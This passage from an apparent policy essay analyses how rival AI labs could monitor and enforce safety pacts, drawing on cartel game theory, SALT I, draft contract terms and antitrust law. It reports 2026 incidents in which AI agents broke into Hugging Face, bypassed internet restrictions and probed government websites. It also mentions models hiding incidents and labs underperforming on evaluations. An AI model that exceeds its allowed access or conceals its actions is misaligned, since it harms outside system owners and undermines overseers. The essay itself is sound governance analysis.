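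A pact can therefore deter breaches more strongly if its members ignore weak evidence. If the labs at the bottom of the table agreed to act only on strong evidence, their false-alarm rate might fall from 20% to 2% and their detection rate from 50% to 30%. The deterrent would rise from 1.9 to 4.3, even though they would miss most breaches.

Adding members makes false alarms more frequent. If each lab sets off a false alarm in 5% of periods, and any alarm ends the pact for everyone, then with the same payoffs a pact of five labs barely holds (the deterrent is 2.2) and a pact of six fails (1.9).

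### Punishing a lab that did nothing wrong

Ending a pact permanently at the first alarm is wasteful when many alarms are false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that a member has secretly produced too much or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree that if the price falls below a set level, called the trigger price, they will all compete normally for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

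In this model, no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they fight anyway because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. Green and Porter illustrate this with a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a ten-week price war, or about one war a year. They chose figures close to the estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

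A temporary breakdown would also suit labs better than a permanent one. If the labs return to the pact T periods after an alarm, the condition becomes

(δ − δ^T)(q − f)(c − p) ÷ (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)f) ≥ d − c.

With the numbers above and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a breakdown must last at least five periods to deter cheating. With five-period breakdowns, the pact would be in force about two-thirds of the time and would be worth 14.6 more to each lab than having no pact. That gain would be 10.5 if the first alarm ended the pact for good and 20 if there were no false alarms. A shorter breakdown always deters less, so if even a permanent breakdown would not deter cheating, as with a 20% false-alarm rate, a temporary one would not either.

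The accused lab might save that pact by disproving the accusation. If labs could disprove half of all false alarms, for example by showing an assessor their records, but no true ones, the false-alarm rate would fall from 20% to 10% and the deterrent would double to 3.8. Each lab would still decide for itself whether to believe the explanation.

A price war between cartel members hurts the firms and helps their customers, but labs that punished each other by abandoning safety tests would put everyone at greater risk. The threat also would not deter rivals who know that a lab will be careful whatever they do. It would be better to retaliate commercially, by releasing a finished and tested model early or by withdrawing shared tools.

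### Three terms that rivals could watch

Publishing a system card on the day of release is the easiest promise to monitor. Rivals can see whether the card has appeared, so they would almost always detect a breach and would rarely raise a false alarm. With q = 1 and f = 0, the deterrent is 18 against a temptation of 2, and complying would still be the better choice if the labs gave next period only half the weight of this one. A competitor can check that the card covers the agreed headings, but not that the staff ran the tests well. The parties would also have to define release, because a lab could offer a model to selected customers for months and call it a preview. California already requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so this term would add most where it required more than the law does.

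A promise to match a rival's release delay needs more careful wording. A rival cannot tell whether a lab is delaying a model or has not finished it, so it cannot check a promise like "We will wait as long as you do". A workable version would name something public, such as "no new flagship model before 1 March" or "no release until 30 days after publishing the test results". A competitor with a finished model can then retaliate within days by releasing it, which shrinks the reward for cheating. If cheating for a 13-week quarter brings a gain of 2, and the gain builds up evenly, cheating for one week brings about 0.15.

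The promise works only between labs with models ready at about the same time. A lab with nothing to release gives up nothing by waiting, and it cannot retaliate if the other releases first. Updates are also likely to cause disputes, since a lab can improve an existing model a good deal without changing its name. A lab that delays a release can still use the model internally, where it may speed up work on the next one.

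A promise to give notice of large new computing clusters can work with slower monitoring. Labs might promise to announce any site above 100 MW at least 90 days before it starts running. Construction takes many months and is visible from above, so rivals could often spot an unannounced site before it opened. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If an unannounced site had a 46% chance of being in the database, the pact in the example could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. The chance would be lower for a lab trying to hide, because it could choose small sites or the standard Amazon buildings that Epoch has trouble assessing.

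Most false alarms about clusters would come from rivals seeing a new building and attributing it to the wrong lab. The term could require each lab to announce the sites it rents as well as those it owns, and to say publicly when it does not use a suspected site. These announcements would also reveal to competitors when a lab's capacity will grow, so labs might accept the requirement only for sites that satellite analysts would find anyway.

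A cap on training compute is much less suitable. An outsider's estimate of a training run's compute can span a factor of eight, so a lab that kept to the cap could look the same as one that broke it. When q is no higher than f, the deterrent is zero or negative, however much the labs value the pact.

### Counting silos

In May 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that relied on this kind of watching. The five-year agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped launchers on submarines. Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo takes a long time to build and is visible from above, whereas a spare missile can be stored in a warehouse.

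No court enforced the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be at risk. Under Article V, each side checked the other's compliance by its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what they were meant to detect. Labs could borrow this idea by promising not to hide which data centres they use, or not to block competitors from buying ordinary access to their models.

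The agreement also produced a false alarm in 1973, when American intelligence noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. Missile silos would have been a violation, but the Soviet side said these were for launch control. According to the State Department's 1978 account of SALT compliance, the two governments discussed the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for such questions, and the United States came to accept the explanation as more intelligence arrived. If the United States had treated the first photographs as proof of a violation, it might have ended an agreement that the Soviet Union was keeping.

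The weakness of SALT I was that it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and during the 1970s both sides fitted more warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep. A pact that limited only large data centres would similarly encourage labs to get more out of the chips they had. OpenAI has already shown that there is room to do this, since GPT-5 performed better than GPT-4.5 even though it very likely took less computation to train.

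### Cartels that could not see prices

Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, had no shared market price to watch in the 1990s, because each seller negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the five main producers used sales quotas instead. Every month the companies sent their sales figures to an executive at one of them, Ajinomoto, who compiled "scorecards" for the others. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The main producers of citric acid ran a similar scheme and hired Swiss auditors to check the reports.

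The lysine cartel's members could not verify most of these figures, and some lied. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, nearly 5% of its quota for 1992. Even so, the agreement largely worked until the cartel ended in mid-1995.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why a cartel member might report its sales honestly when a higher figure costs it money. If everyone knows the total size of the market, a shortfall in the reports shows that someone has lied, but not who. When the total is uncertain, the cartel can still discourage lying by becoming more likely to collapse as the reported total falls. Like Green and Porter's firms, it sometimes collapses even when everyone has told the truth. The scheme works only if the market is fairly predictable. In one version of Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the highest possible total must be less than three times the lowest for three firms,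 less than twice the lowest for four, and less than 1.67 times the lowest for five.

Labs could report their computing capacity in the same way and compare the sum with an outside estimate. Epoch AI's ranges for five labs at the end of 2025 add up to between 4.3 and 8.8 million H100-equivalents. The errors in the individual estimates would partly cancel, so the range for the total should be narrower, but a lab could still misreport its capacity by a large amount without being detected. Purchase records can prove that a lab bought certain chips but not that it bought no others.

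The cartels' purchases from each other are probably the more useful idea, because they let a company pay for exceeding its quota without ending the agreement. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 did this openly. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 a ton. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), by the economist Jonathan Levin, found that when effort is hidden, the best self-enforcing contract can use just two levels of pay. A pact might similarly need only one fixed payment for an alarm rather than a scale of fines.

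Suppose rivals catch a cheating lab half the time and wrongly accuse an honest lab in 10% of periods. Cheating then raises a lab's chance of having to pay by 40 percentage points, so a payment of 5 cancels the temptation of 2. A wrongly accused lab would still pay, because refusing would end a pact worth 18 to it from the next period on. Honest labs would on average receive as much as they paid, so the pact would keep its full value of 20, almost twice what it is worth when the first alarm ends it. Payments would also work at a false-alarm rate of 20%, at which the threat of ending the pact would not deter cheating.

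However, labs that received the money would have a reason to accuse each other. Paying it into a fund for safety research would remove that motive, though at the 10% rate it would reduce the pact's value to each lab from 20 to 15. The pact could also raise legal concerns. The lysine and citric acid cartels were illegal, and most of what Harrington and Skrzypacz report about them comes from European Commission decisions. A safety pact in which competitors exchanged output figures and compensated each other would look similar enough that the labs would probably want regulators to approve it first.

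### When a lab needs the pact less

The pact becomes harder to sustain when the alternative to it improves, because the deterrent weakens. In the example with 10% false alarms, if p, the payoff without the pact, rises from 1 to 2, the deterrent halves to 1.9 and the pact fails.

Regulation can weaken informal promises between labs. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that if an employer can write a good enough enforceable contract, she can no longer make a believable unwritten promise, because she can fall back on the contract after breaking her word. Similarly, if the law made unrestrained competition almost as safe as a pact, labs would have less reason to keep the pact's unprovable terms. The law could still be worth having, since it might achieve more than the pact did, but labs could not assume that their informal promises would survive it unchanged.

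In the same model, improving the enforceable contract can also strengthen the unwritten promise. This happens when the enforceable contract is too crude to keep the worker by itself, because improving it makes the relationship more valuable, and the employer would lose that relationship by cheating. Watson (2021) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts combine the two kinds of enforcement. For labs, the best additions would be benefits that a lab would lose by cheating, such as a shared assessor who works only for members, because these raise c without raising p.

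A lab may also hide how well it would do on its own. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), the economist Marina Halac considered an employer who alone knows how good her alternatives are. If the employer sets the terms, she wants to make her alternatives look worse than they are, so that the worker trusts her promises, and then break those promises. A lab with a strong unreleased model is in a similar position, because its rivals would judge its incentive to cooperate by its public models and might trust it too much.

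### A lead that retaliation cannot undo

Retaliation deters a lab only if there is a later period in which it hurts. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy note that in the last period of a relationship the employer will not pay the bonus, so the worker, who expects this, will not make the effort. Cooperation can survive if nobody knows which period will be the last, but the chance of an ending makes future losses count for less. In the example, the deterrent falls from 3.8 to 2.4 if there is a 10% chance each period that the race between labs ends and cooperation stops mattering. With a 20% chance it falls to 1.6, and the pact fails.

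A decisive lead is worse, because the cheating lab itself causes the ending. Suppose a breach might put a lab so far ahead that it earns 5 in every later period, whatever its rivals do. That outcome is worth 50. Complying is worth 20.5 when false alarms run at 10%, and a breach that brings no lead is worth 18.7. Cheating is therefore worth more than complying once the chance of a decisive lead exceeds about 6%. Better monitoring only raises that threshold. Even if rivals caught every breach by the next period and never raised a false alarm, cheating would still be worth more once the chance exceeded 44%.

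Nobody knows how likely such a lead is in AI. A lab whose systems do much of its research might use a few undetected months to pull away, with each model speeding up work on the next. Even without a decisive lead, faster progress makes each week of cheating worth more. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, six weeks of secret training would bring as much progress as about eleven weeks used to. In 1972, a few extra silos gave neither superpower a comparable advantage, because both kept missiles on submarines that could strike back after an attack.

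Labs can limit the damage from cheating by dividing a long promise into short ones. Suppose a lab plans to hold back a release for twelve weeks, but renews the promise each Monday only if its rivals are still waiting. A rival that cheats then gains a head start of at most about a week. This works only if each lab can see within the week what the others have done. Rivals see a release the same day, but they may never see a training run restart inside a data centre, so weekly renewals would not protect a lab that had paused its own training in exchange for a rival's pause.

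## Which safety terms can rest on provable facts, and what can be done about private ones?

A promise to pause training therefore needs an adjudicator with access to the lab's records. The adjudicator also has to work from the words of the pact. To rule on a breach, it needs a quantity or event that the pact defines, a record that shows it, a date, a named person who certifies the record, and a penalty.

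A lawsuit over Anthropic's subscriptions shows why a numerical term should state what it applies to. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that Anthropic advertised its Claude Max plans as providing "5x or 20x more usage" than cheaper plans. Two subscribers sued, saying that they got this multiple in each five-hour session but that their weekly limits did not rise in proportion. Anthropic replied that reasonable customers would take the phrase to mean usage per session. In November a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco found it plausible that customers would take it to mean usage per month, and let claims for deceptive advertising and breach of contract go ahead. A cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is similarly ambiguous unless the pact says whether it applies to a training run, a model or a year.

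The White House Accord leaves out much more. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that, under the accord, a committee of each company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the labs, the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no deadlines or consequences. An adjudicator could find out whether a company had set up the committee, but could not rule that a company without one was in breach, because the accord gives no deadline for setting it up.

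The penalty has to outweigh what the lab would gain. If a lab expects to gain g from a breach and the adjudicator would catch the breach with probability s, a penalty F deters the lab only if

s × F ≥ g.

Suppose a lab expects an oversized model to earn it an extra $500 million. To deter the lab, the penalty has to be at least $1 billion if the auditor catches half of all breaches, and $5 billion if the auditor catches a tenth. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the state caught every breach. American courts generally enforce a payment fixed in a contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a punishment. A payment of ten times the gain would be hard to defend as an estimate, so penalties of that size would probably have to come from a statute.

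### Three terms in plain words

A compute cap could read:

> Until 31 December 2027, no lab will use more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to develop any one model. The count covers computation in any number format, including pretraining, RL, producing the model's training data and training any earlier model it starts from. The lab will record every training job and send the auditor a hash of the record each day. The executive in charge of computing will certify the total within 30 days of the end of training. A lab that exceeds the cap will pay $1 billion, plus $100 million for each 10% of excess.

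An auditor who can check the lab's compute logs could apply this cap. But a lab could train two specialised models on 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP each and have them work together in one product, trained with almost twice the compute the cap allows. It could also gain capability without exceeding the cap by finding better training methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or by letting a finished model reason for longer, which sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzles. Extra clauses could deal with some of this, but the cap would still limit computation, while the labs' main concern is capability. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit on operations needs a separate analysis to show that it reduces the danger.

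A term on incidents could read:

> A lab will report to the adjudicator within 72 hours after an employee or a monitoring program first records that one of its models has entered an outside computer system without the owner's permission. The report will state the time, the model, the system and whether the access continues. The head of security will sign it. The lab will pay $10 million for each day of delay.

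The deadline runs from when the lab records an incident, so a lab that monitors little would rarely have to report anything, which is the same gap as in California's deadline. A lab could also hide a serious break-in among thousands of reports about trivial ones. To estimate how many incidents the lab misses, the auditor could stage harmless ones without warning. If the lab reported 12 of 20 staged incidents, it would be catching about 60%, and 30 reports of real incidents would suggest that about 50 had happened. The true number would be higher if real incidents are harder to notice than staged ones, which is likely when a model is trying to hide them.

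An annual audit could rest on this wording:

> By 31 March each year, an auditor the labs chose jointly will tell the adjudicator, yes or no, whether the lab kept each term during the previous calendar year. The auditor will list everything it asked for and did not receive. The chair of the board's safety committee will sign the lab's reply. If no finding arrives, the adjudicator will treat the lab as in breach.

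The last sentence matters most, because without it a lab with something to hide would obstruct the audit. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Their solution is to presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, or to treat the refusal itself as a breach.

Even so, a breach in January 2027 might go undiscovered until March 2028. The auditor might check only documents and never test a safeguard. The draft also doesn't require the lab to fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves. She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she said, evaluation could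 become "a checkbox exercise".

### Twelve terms compared

| Term | Fact it depends on | Group | Who would judge it | Form it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card at release | Whether the card appeared | Observable and provable | A court; rivals can see it too | Fixed duty with a fine | A thin card is enough |
| Give notice of computing sites above 100 MW | When a site opens and who uses it | Mostly observable; contracts can prove it | Rivals, or a court that can read the contracts | Self-enforcing promise | Small and rented sites |
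| Cap training compute | Operations used | Provable from audited logs | Compute auditor | Limit with payments that rise with the excess | Better methods; unlisted chips |
| Pause large training runs | That no large run took place | Private unless an auditor can account for every chip | Auditor with access to all computing | Short pause with daily records | Runs that look like experiments |
| Evaluate before internal deployment | Dates of the tests and of first use | Provable from logs | Embedded assessor or regulator | Named tests before first use | Half-hearted testing |
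| Not deploy a named model | Whether customers or staff use it | Release is observable; internal use is private | Rivals for release; an assessor for internal use | Self-enforcing promise plus a signed statement | Staff can call their use "testing" |
| Report serious incidents in 72 hours | What the lab knew, and when | Private at first; records may prove it later | Regulator | Deadline with daily payments | Labs that don't look find nothing |
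| Train only on safe data | Whether the data could make a model dangerous | Private; the absence of listed material is provable | Auditor who can search the data | Ban on listed material | Dangerous data outside the list |
| Keep private reasoning out of scoring | What the scoring code received | Provable from training records | Assessor with access to them | Random checks plus a signed statement | Small samples miss rare errors |
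| Protect model weights | Whether a skilled thief would fail | Private; specific measures are provable | Government agency or hired attackers | Pass-or-fail test against a standard | A pass covers one team on one occasion |
| Spend a fifth of research compute on safety | What each job was for | Private | Accountant | Signed statement | Generous labelling |
| Undergo an annual audit | Whether a finding arrived | Provable | Adjudicator | Fixed duty; silence counts as a breach | A lenient auditor |

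If a lab promises not to deploy a named model, external use is easier to track than internal use. Internal use would appear only in the lab's access logs, and some of it is unavoidable, since staff have to run a model to test it. A workable term would list the people who may use the model and the tasks they may give it, so that an assessor could check the logs for other users or tasks.

### What silence suggests about a fact that is easy to prove

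Economists have an argument for counting a missing audit as a breach. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of someone selling a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains. He cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to tell them the exact number.

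Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data but not falsify them. If the data cost nothing to communicate and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman shows everything.

Suppose five labs have scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and each can prove its score at no cost. Rivals know the range of scores but not which lab got which. If every lab stayed silent, rivals would assume the average, 50, so the labs with 90 and 70 would publish. The average of the remaining scores is 30, so the lab with 50 would publish too. That leaves an average of 20, so the lab with 30 would also publish. Rivals could then infer that the silent lab scored 10.

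This no longer works if proving a score does a lab substantial harm. If publishing a score reveals secrets worth 25 points to a lab, only the labs with 90 and 70 publish. The lab with 50 would net 25 by publishing, which is worse than the average of 30 that rivals attribute to the silent labs. Rivals therefore cannot tell this mediocre lab from the two bad ones that also stay silent.

It also breaks down if rivals don't know whether a lab has the information. Suppose each lab has only an even chance of having run the test, and the labs that have not run it are no better or worse than the others. Labs that scored 50 or more will publish. A silent lab may have scored 10 or 30, or may never have run the test, and the average over these possibilities is about 41. Rivals will therefore treat a silent lab that scored 10 as if it had scored about 41, and a lab that expects a bad score has a reason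 not to run the test.

Labs also have several audiences, whereas Grossman's seller cares only about the price. Proof that an unreleased model is very capable may please investors but also alarm rivals into speeding up, so a lab's silence could mean that its model is weak or that it is strong. Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that a third party can easily check. "Our training is safe" is like two claims he excludes: a seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy, and a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Nobody can say exactly what would make any of these claims false.

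A pact could make silence more informative by requiring each lab to state, by a fixed date, which of the agreed tests it has run. Such a statement is easy to prove and reveals little. If a lab admits to running a test but withholds the result, other labs can suspect a bad score, much as buyers suspect the apple seller who has counted his apples but won't give the number. The pact would also have to restrict the reasons for withholding results, or a lab could call any bad score "commercially sensitive".

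### Three ways to deal with a private fact

When a fact is private, the labs can use a provable stand-in for it, ask someone to sign a statement about it, or leave it out of the agreement and limit the harm in some other way.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes stand-ins for tests that are too dangerous to run. It covers if-then commitments, in which a lab promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a named dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. One such capability is coaching a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean giving novices the model and some equipment and seeing whether they succeed, which nobody can responsibly do. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless microbe but pose similar difficulties. They can also find where a human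 expert's advice helps novices most, then check whether the model gives similar advice. When the primer was written, they most often just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

The questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has it, because knowing the answers is not the same as guiding a novice through the work. A pact can still require the safeguards whenever a model answers more than a set share correctly, and an adjudicator can apply that rule without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The rule would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, so labs would have a reason to aim for low scores, which a tester can easily get by prompting a model lazily. Belfield suggests that a lab name its evaluators before training starts and state how many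 weeks they will have. Outsiders can then check at release whether the evaluators got that time, though not how well they used it.

An agreement can also use an outcome as a stand-in for a private fact. Grossman points out that buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built, but they can verify a breakdown, so a maker can guarantee against breakdowns. If poorly built cars break down more often, the guarantee costs a bad maker more than a good one. In his model, buyers who see less than a full guarantee conclude that the seller is hiding something. A lab could similarly deposit $1 billion that it would lose if one of its models broke into an outsider's system. If the chance of this is 1% a year for a careful lab and 5% for a careless one, the careful lab would lose $10 million a year on average and the careless one $50 million. Being careful would then save a lab $40 million a year, so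 it would take precautions that cost less than that.

Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but break-ins also depend on other people, such as the testing partner that Anthropic blamed for leaving an internet connection open. A deposit works best for harms that victims will report, as Hugging Face did in July, and badly for a rare catastrophe, which could cost far more than any lab owns.

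When someone at a lab signs a safety statement, an adjudicator only has to decide whether the signer knew it was false, not whether the lab was safe. American financial law already uses this approach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if it is wilful. A private agreement between labs cannot impose prison sentences, but if the labs sent their statements to a federal agency, a deliberate and material lie would generally be a federal crime.

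The threat also depends on how many people know the truth. If 20 employees know about a breach and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. If only three people know, it is about 9%. Signed statements therefore work better for facts widely known inside a lab, such as whether a model is in daily use, than for the private plans of two executives.

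They are of little use for facts the lab does not know, such as OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack before it traced the agents involved. An executive can also avoid lying by not asking questions. Pacts can reduce this problem by having people certify what they did, such as "I read 100 randomly chosen examples of what the scoring code received, and none contained the model's private reasoning." Someone else can repeat that check, and the signer cannot claim ignorance about it.

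When even the lab does not know a fact, such as whether a new model will try to break out of a test, it may be better to limit the harm the model could do. Labs could agree to test hacking abilities only on machines with no connection to the outside world. An inspector can check for cables and transmitters without knowing how the model will behave. To guard against theft, the Carnegie primer similarly proposes that a developer who cannot yet protect a dangerous model should not even store it. Such limits also apply to models that would have been harmless. Isolation would be impractical for products meant to use the internet, so labs would have to rely on tests and signed statements for those models.

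### Would proof expose the labs' secrets?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must show each side that the other is complying without revealing so much that it threatens anyone's security. An inspector who can count a country's weapons, for example, may also learn where they are, which would help an enemy bomb them. Often no arrangement meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

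AI labs face a commercial version of this problem, because an auditor who confirms what went into a model may learn how to build it. The burden is heaviest for the leading lab, which has the most valuable methods to lose. Its rivals also have the most reason to insist on inspecting it thoroughly, because its breaches would matter most to them.

The auditor could tell the other labs only whether a lab complied. Even that can reveal too much, because thieves who learned that a lab had failed its security test would know which lab to target. The auditor could instead tell the lab and the adjudicator at once, and the other members only after the lab has had, say, 60 days to fix the problem. That delay would be harmless for a security standard, but a six-week pause would be over before the other members learned of a violation, so the pact would need to set a separate delay for each term.

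Labs can also choose terms whose evidence is less sensitive. Total compute and a list of dates reveal much less than training data or reward code. The objection is strongest where the evidence is itself the secret, as with a new training method. Until someone builds the trusted clusters Shavit proposed, terms about training methods will probably have to rely on embedded assessors and signed statements.

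### Would the agreement be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing safe harbors, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly protect such arrangements.

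In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In late October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate itself from the case and move to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

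Some terms carry much less antitrust risk than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that in 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Labs could probably share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on the same basis. Agreements on release timing, training investment and the pace of development are riskier. This makes drafting a pact harder, because dates and quantities are the easiest things to prove. The compute cap is the most precise of the three draft terms and probably the most likely to draw a lawsuit.

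Keeping the agreement informal may not remove the antitrust risk. American law lets each company decide on its own to slow down, but plaintiffs can argue that labs that matched each other's delays had an understanding. European enforcers do not need to show a formal agreement, and concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

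Passing information through a third party reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it. In two recent cases about pricing software, American appeals courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' confidential data, so an auditor who kept each lab's figures separate and reported only whether each lab complied would be easier to defend than one who circulated the figures. But British regulators are investigating hotel chains over suspected information-sharing through a common data provider. And if the term itself is an illegal limit on output, checking it confidentially doesn't make it legal.

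*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Officials have been unreceptive. Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading labs from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any lab with a concern.

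Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful. Labs that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

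A lab could ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favorable letter would give some reassurance, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The contract might also still be unenforceable, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. A lab that broke the cap could argue in its defense that the cap was unlawful, and it might win without disputing the auditor's figures.

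Labs can avoid this problem if a law imposes the term on all of them, since obeying a statute is not an agreement between competitors. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require labs to bring outside evaluators into their development work. A compute cap would need a separate law, and Congress would have to decide what counts as one model.

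## Could rivals have checked the pauses and limits announced in 2026?

No statute or contract bound labs to the pauses they announced in 2026. Each lab decided alone to stop some of its work, described the decision in its own words and judged for itself when to start again. The table sorts four of these announcements.

| Announcement | What a rival could infer | What an outsider could prove | What only the lab knew |
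|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some RL training in August | GPT-6 Astra still reached customers on 3 September | That OpenAI announced the pause | Which jobs stopped, and what the chips did instead |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September | It was evaluating new models again by mid-November | That OpenAI announced the pause | Which models it covered, and when it ended |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January | Almost nothing before the new model appears | That Anthropic told investors about a delay | The original start date |
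| Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new model helps build the next | Nothing | That Anthropic's chief executive announced the rule | Which jobs use the model during the wait |

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August, five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" RL training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

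"Deployment-focused" presumably meant training that prepares models for customers. Experimental RL could have continued on the same chips, and nobody outside OpenAI could have told the two kinds of job apart. Competitors saw GPT-6 Astra begin to reach customers six days after the pause ended. They could infer that the pause had not delayed that release for long, but not how much sooner OpenAI would have released the model without it.

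The September pause seemed broader, but its scope was unclear. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted OpenAI as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference (running a finished model), all training of those models stopped. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because it involves only predicting text, without tools. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused "training and evaluation" of these models. This supports the broader reading, but they did not mention pretraining.

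Press accounts also gave different reasons for the pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

Altman and Brockman gave no end date either, so a rival would have to infer one from later events. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra 53 days later. If that model counted as one of its most capable, OpenAI must have resumed evaluating before the release. OpenAI also published a success rate for its research agents in October, which suggests that agents were using tools again that month, unless they ran on models that the pause did not cover. A rival could therefore conclude in November that the full pause had lasted less than eight weeks. In early October, when it might have been deciding whether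 to stop its own training, the rival had no evidence of the pause beyond OpenAI's own statement.

An adjudicator with access to the cloud companies' records and OpenAI's job logs could have checked the pauses better than rivals could, but OpenAI has not reported showing either to an outsider for that purpose.

### Two accounts of Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, summarised the first essay as a three-step plan. First, labs would give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He had committed Anthropic to the first step alone.

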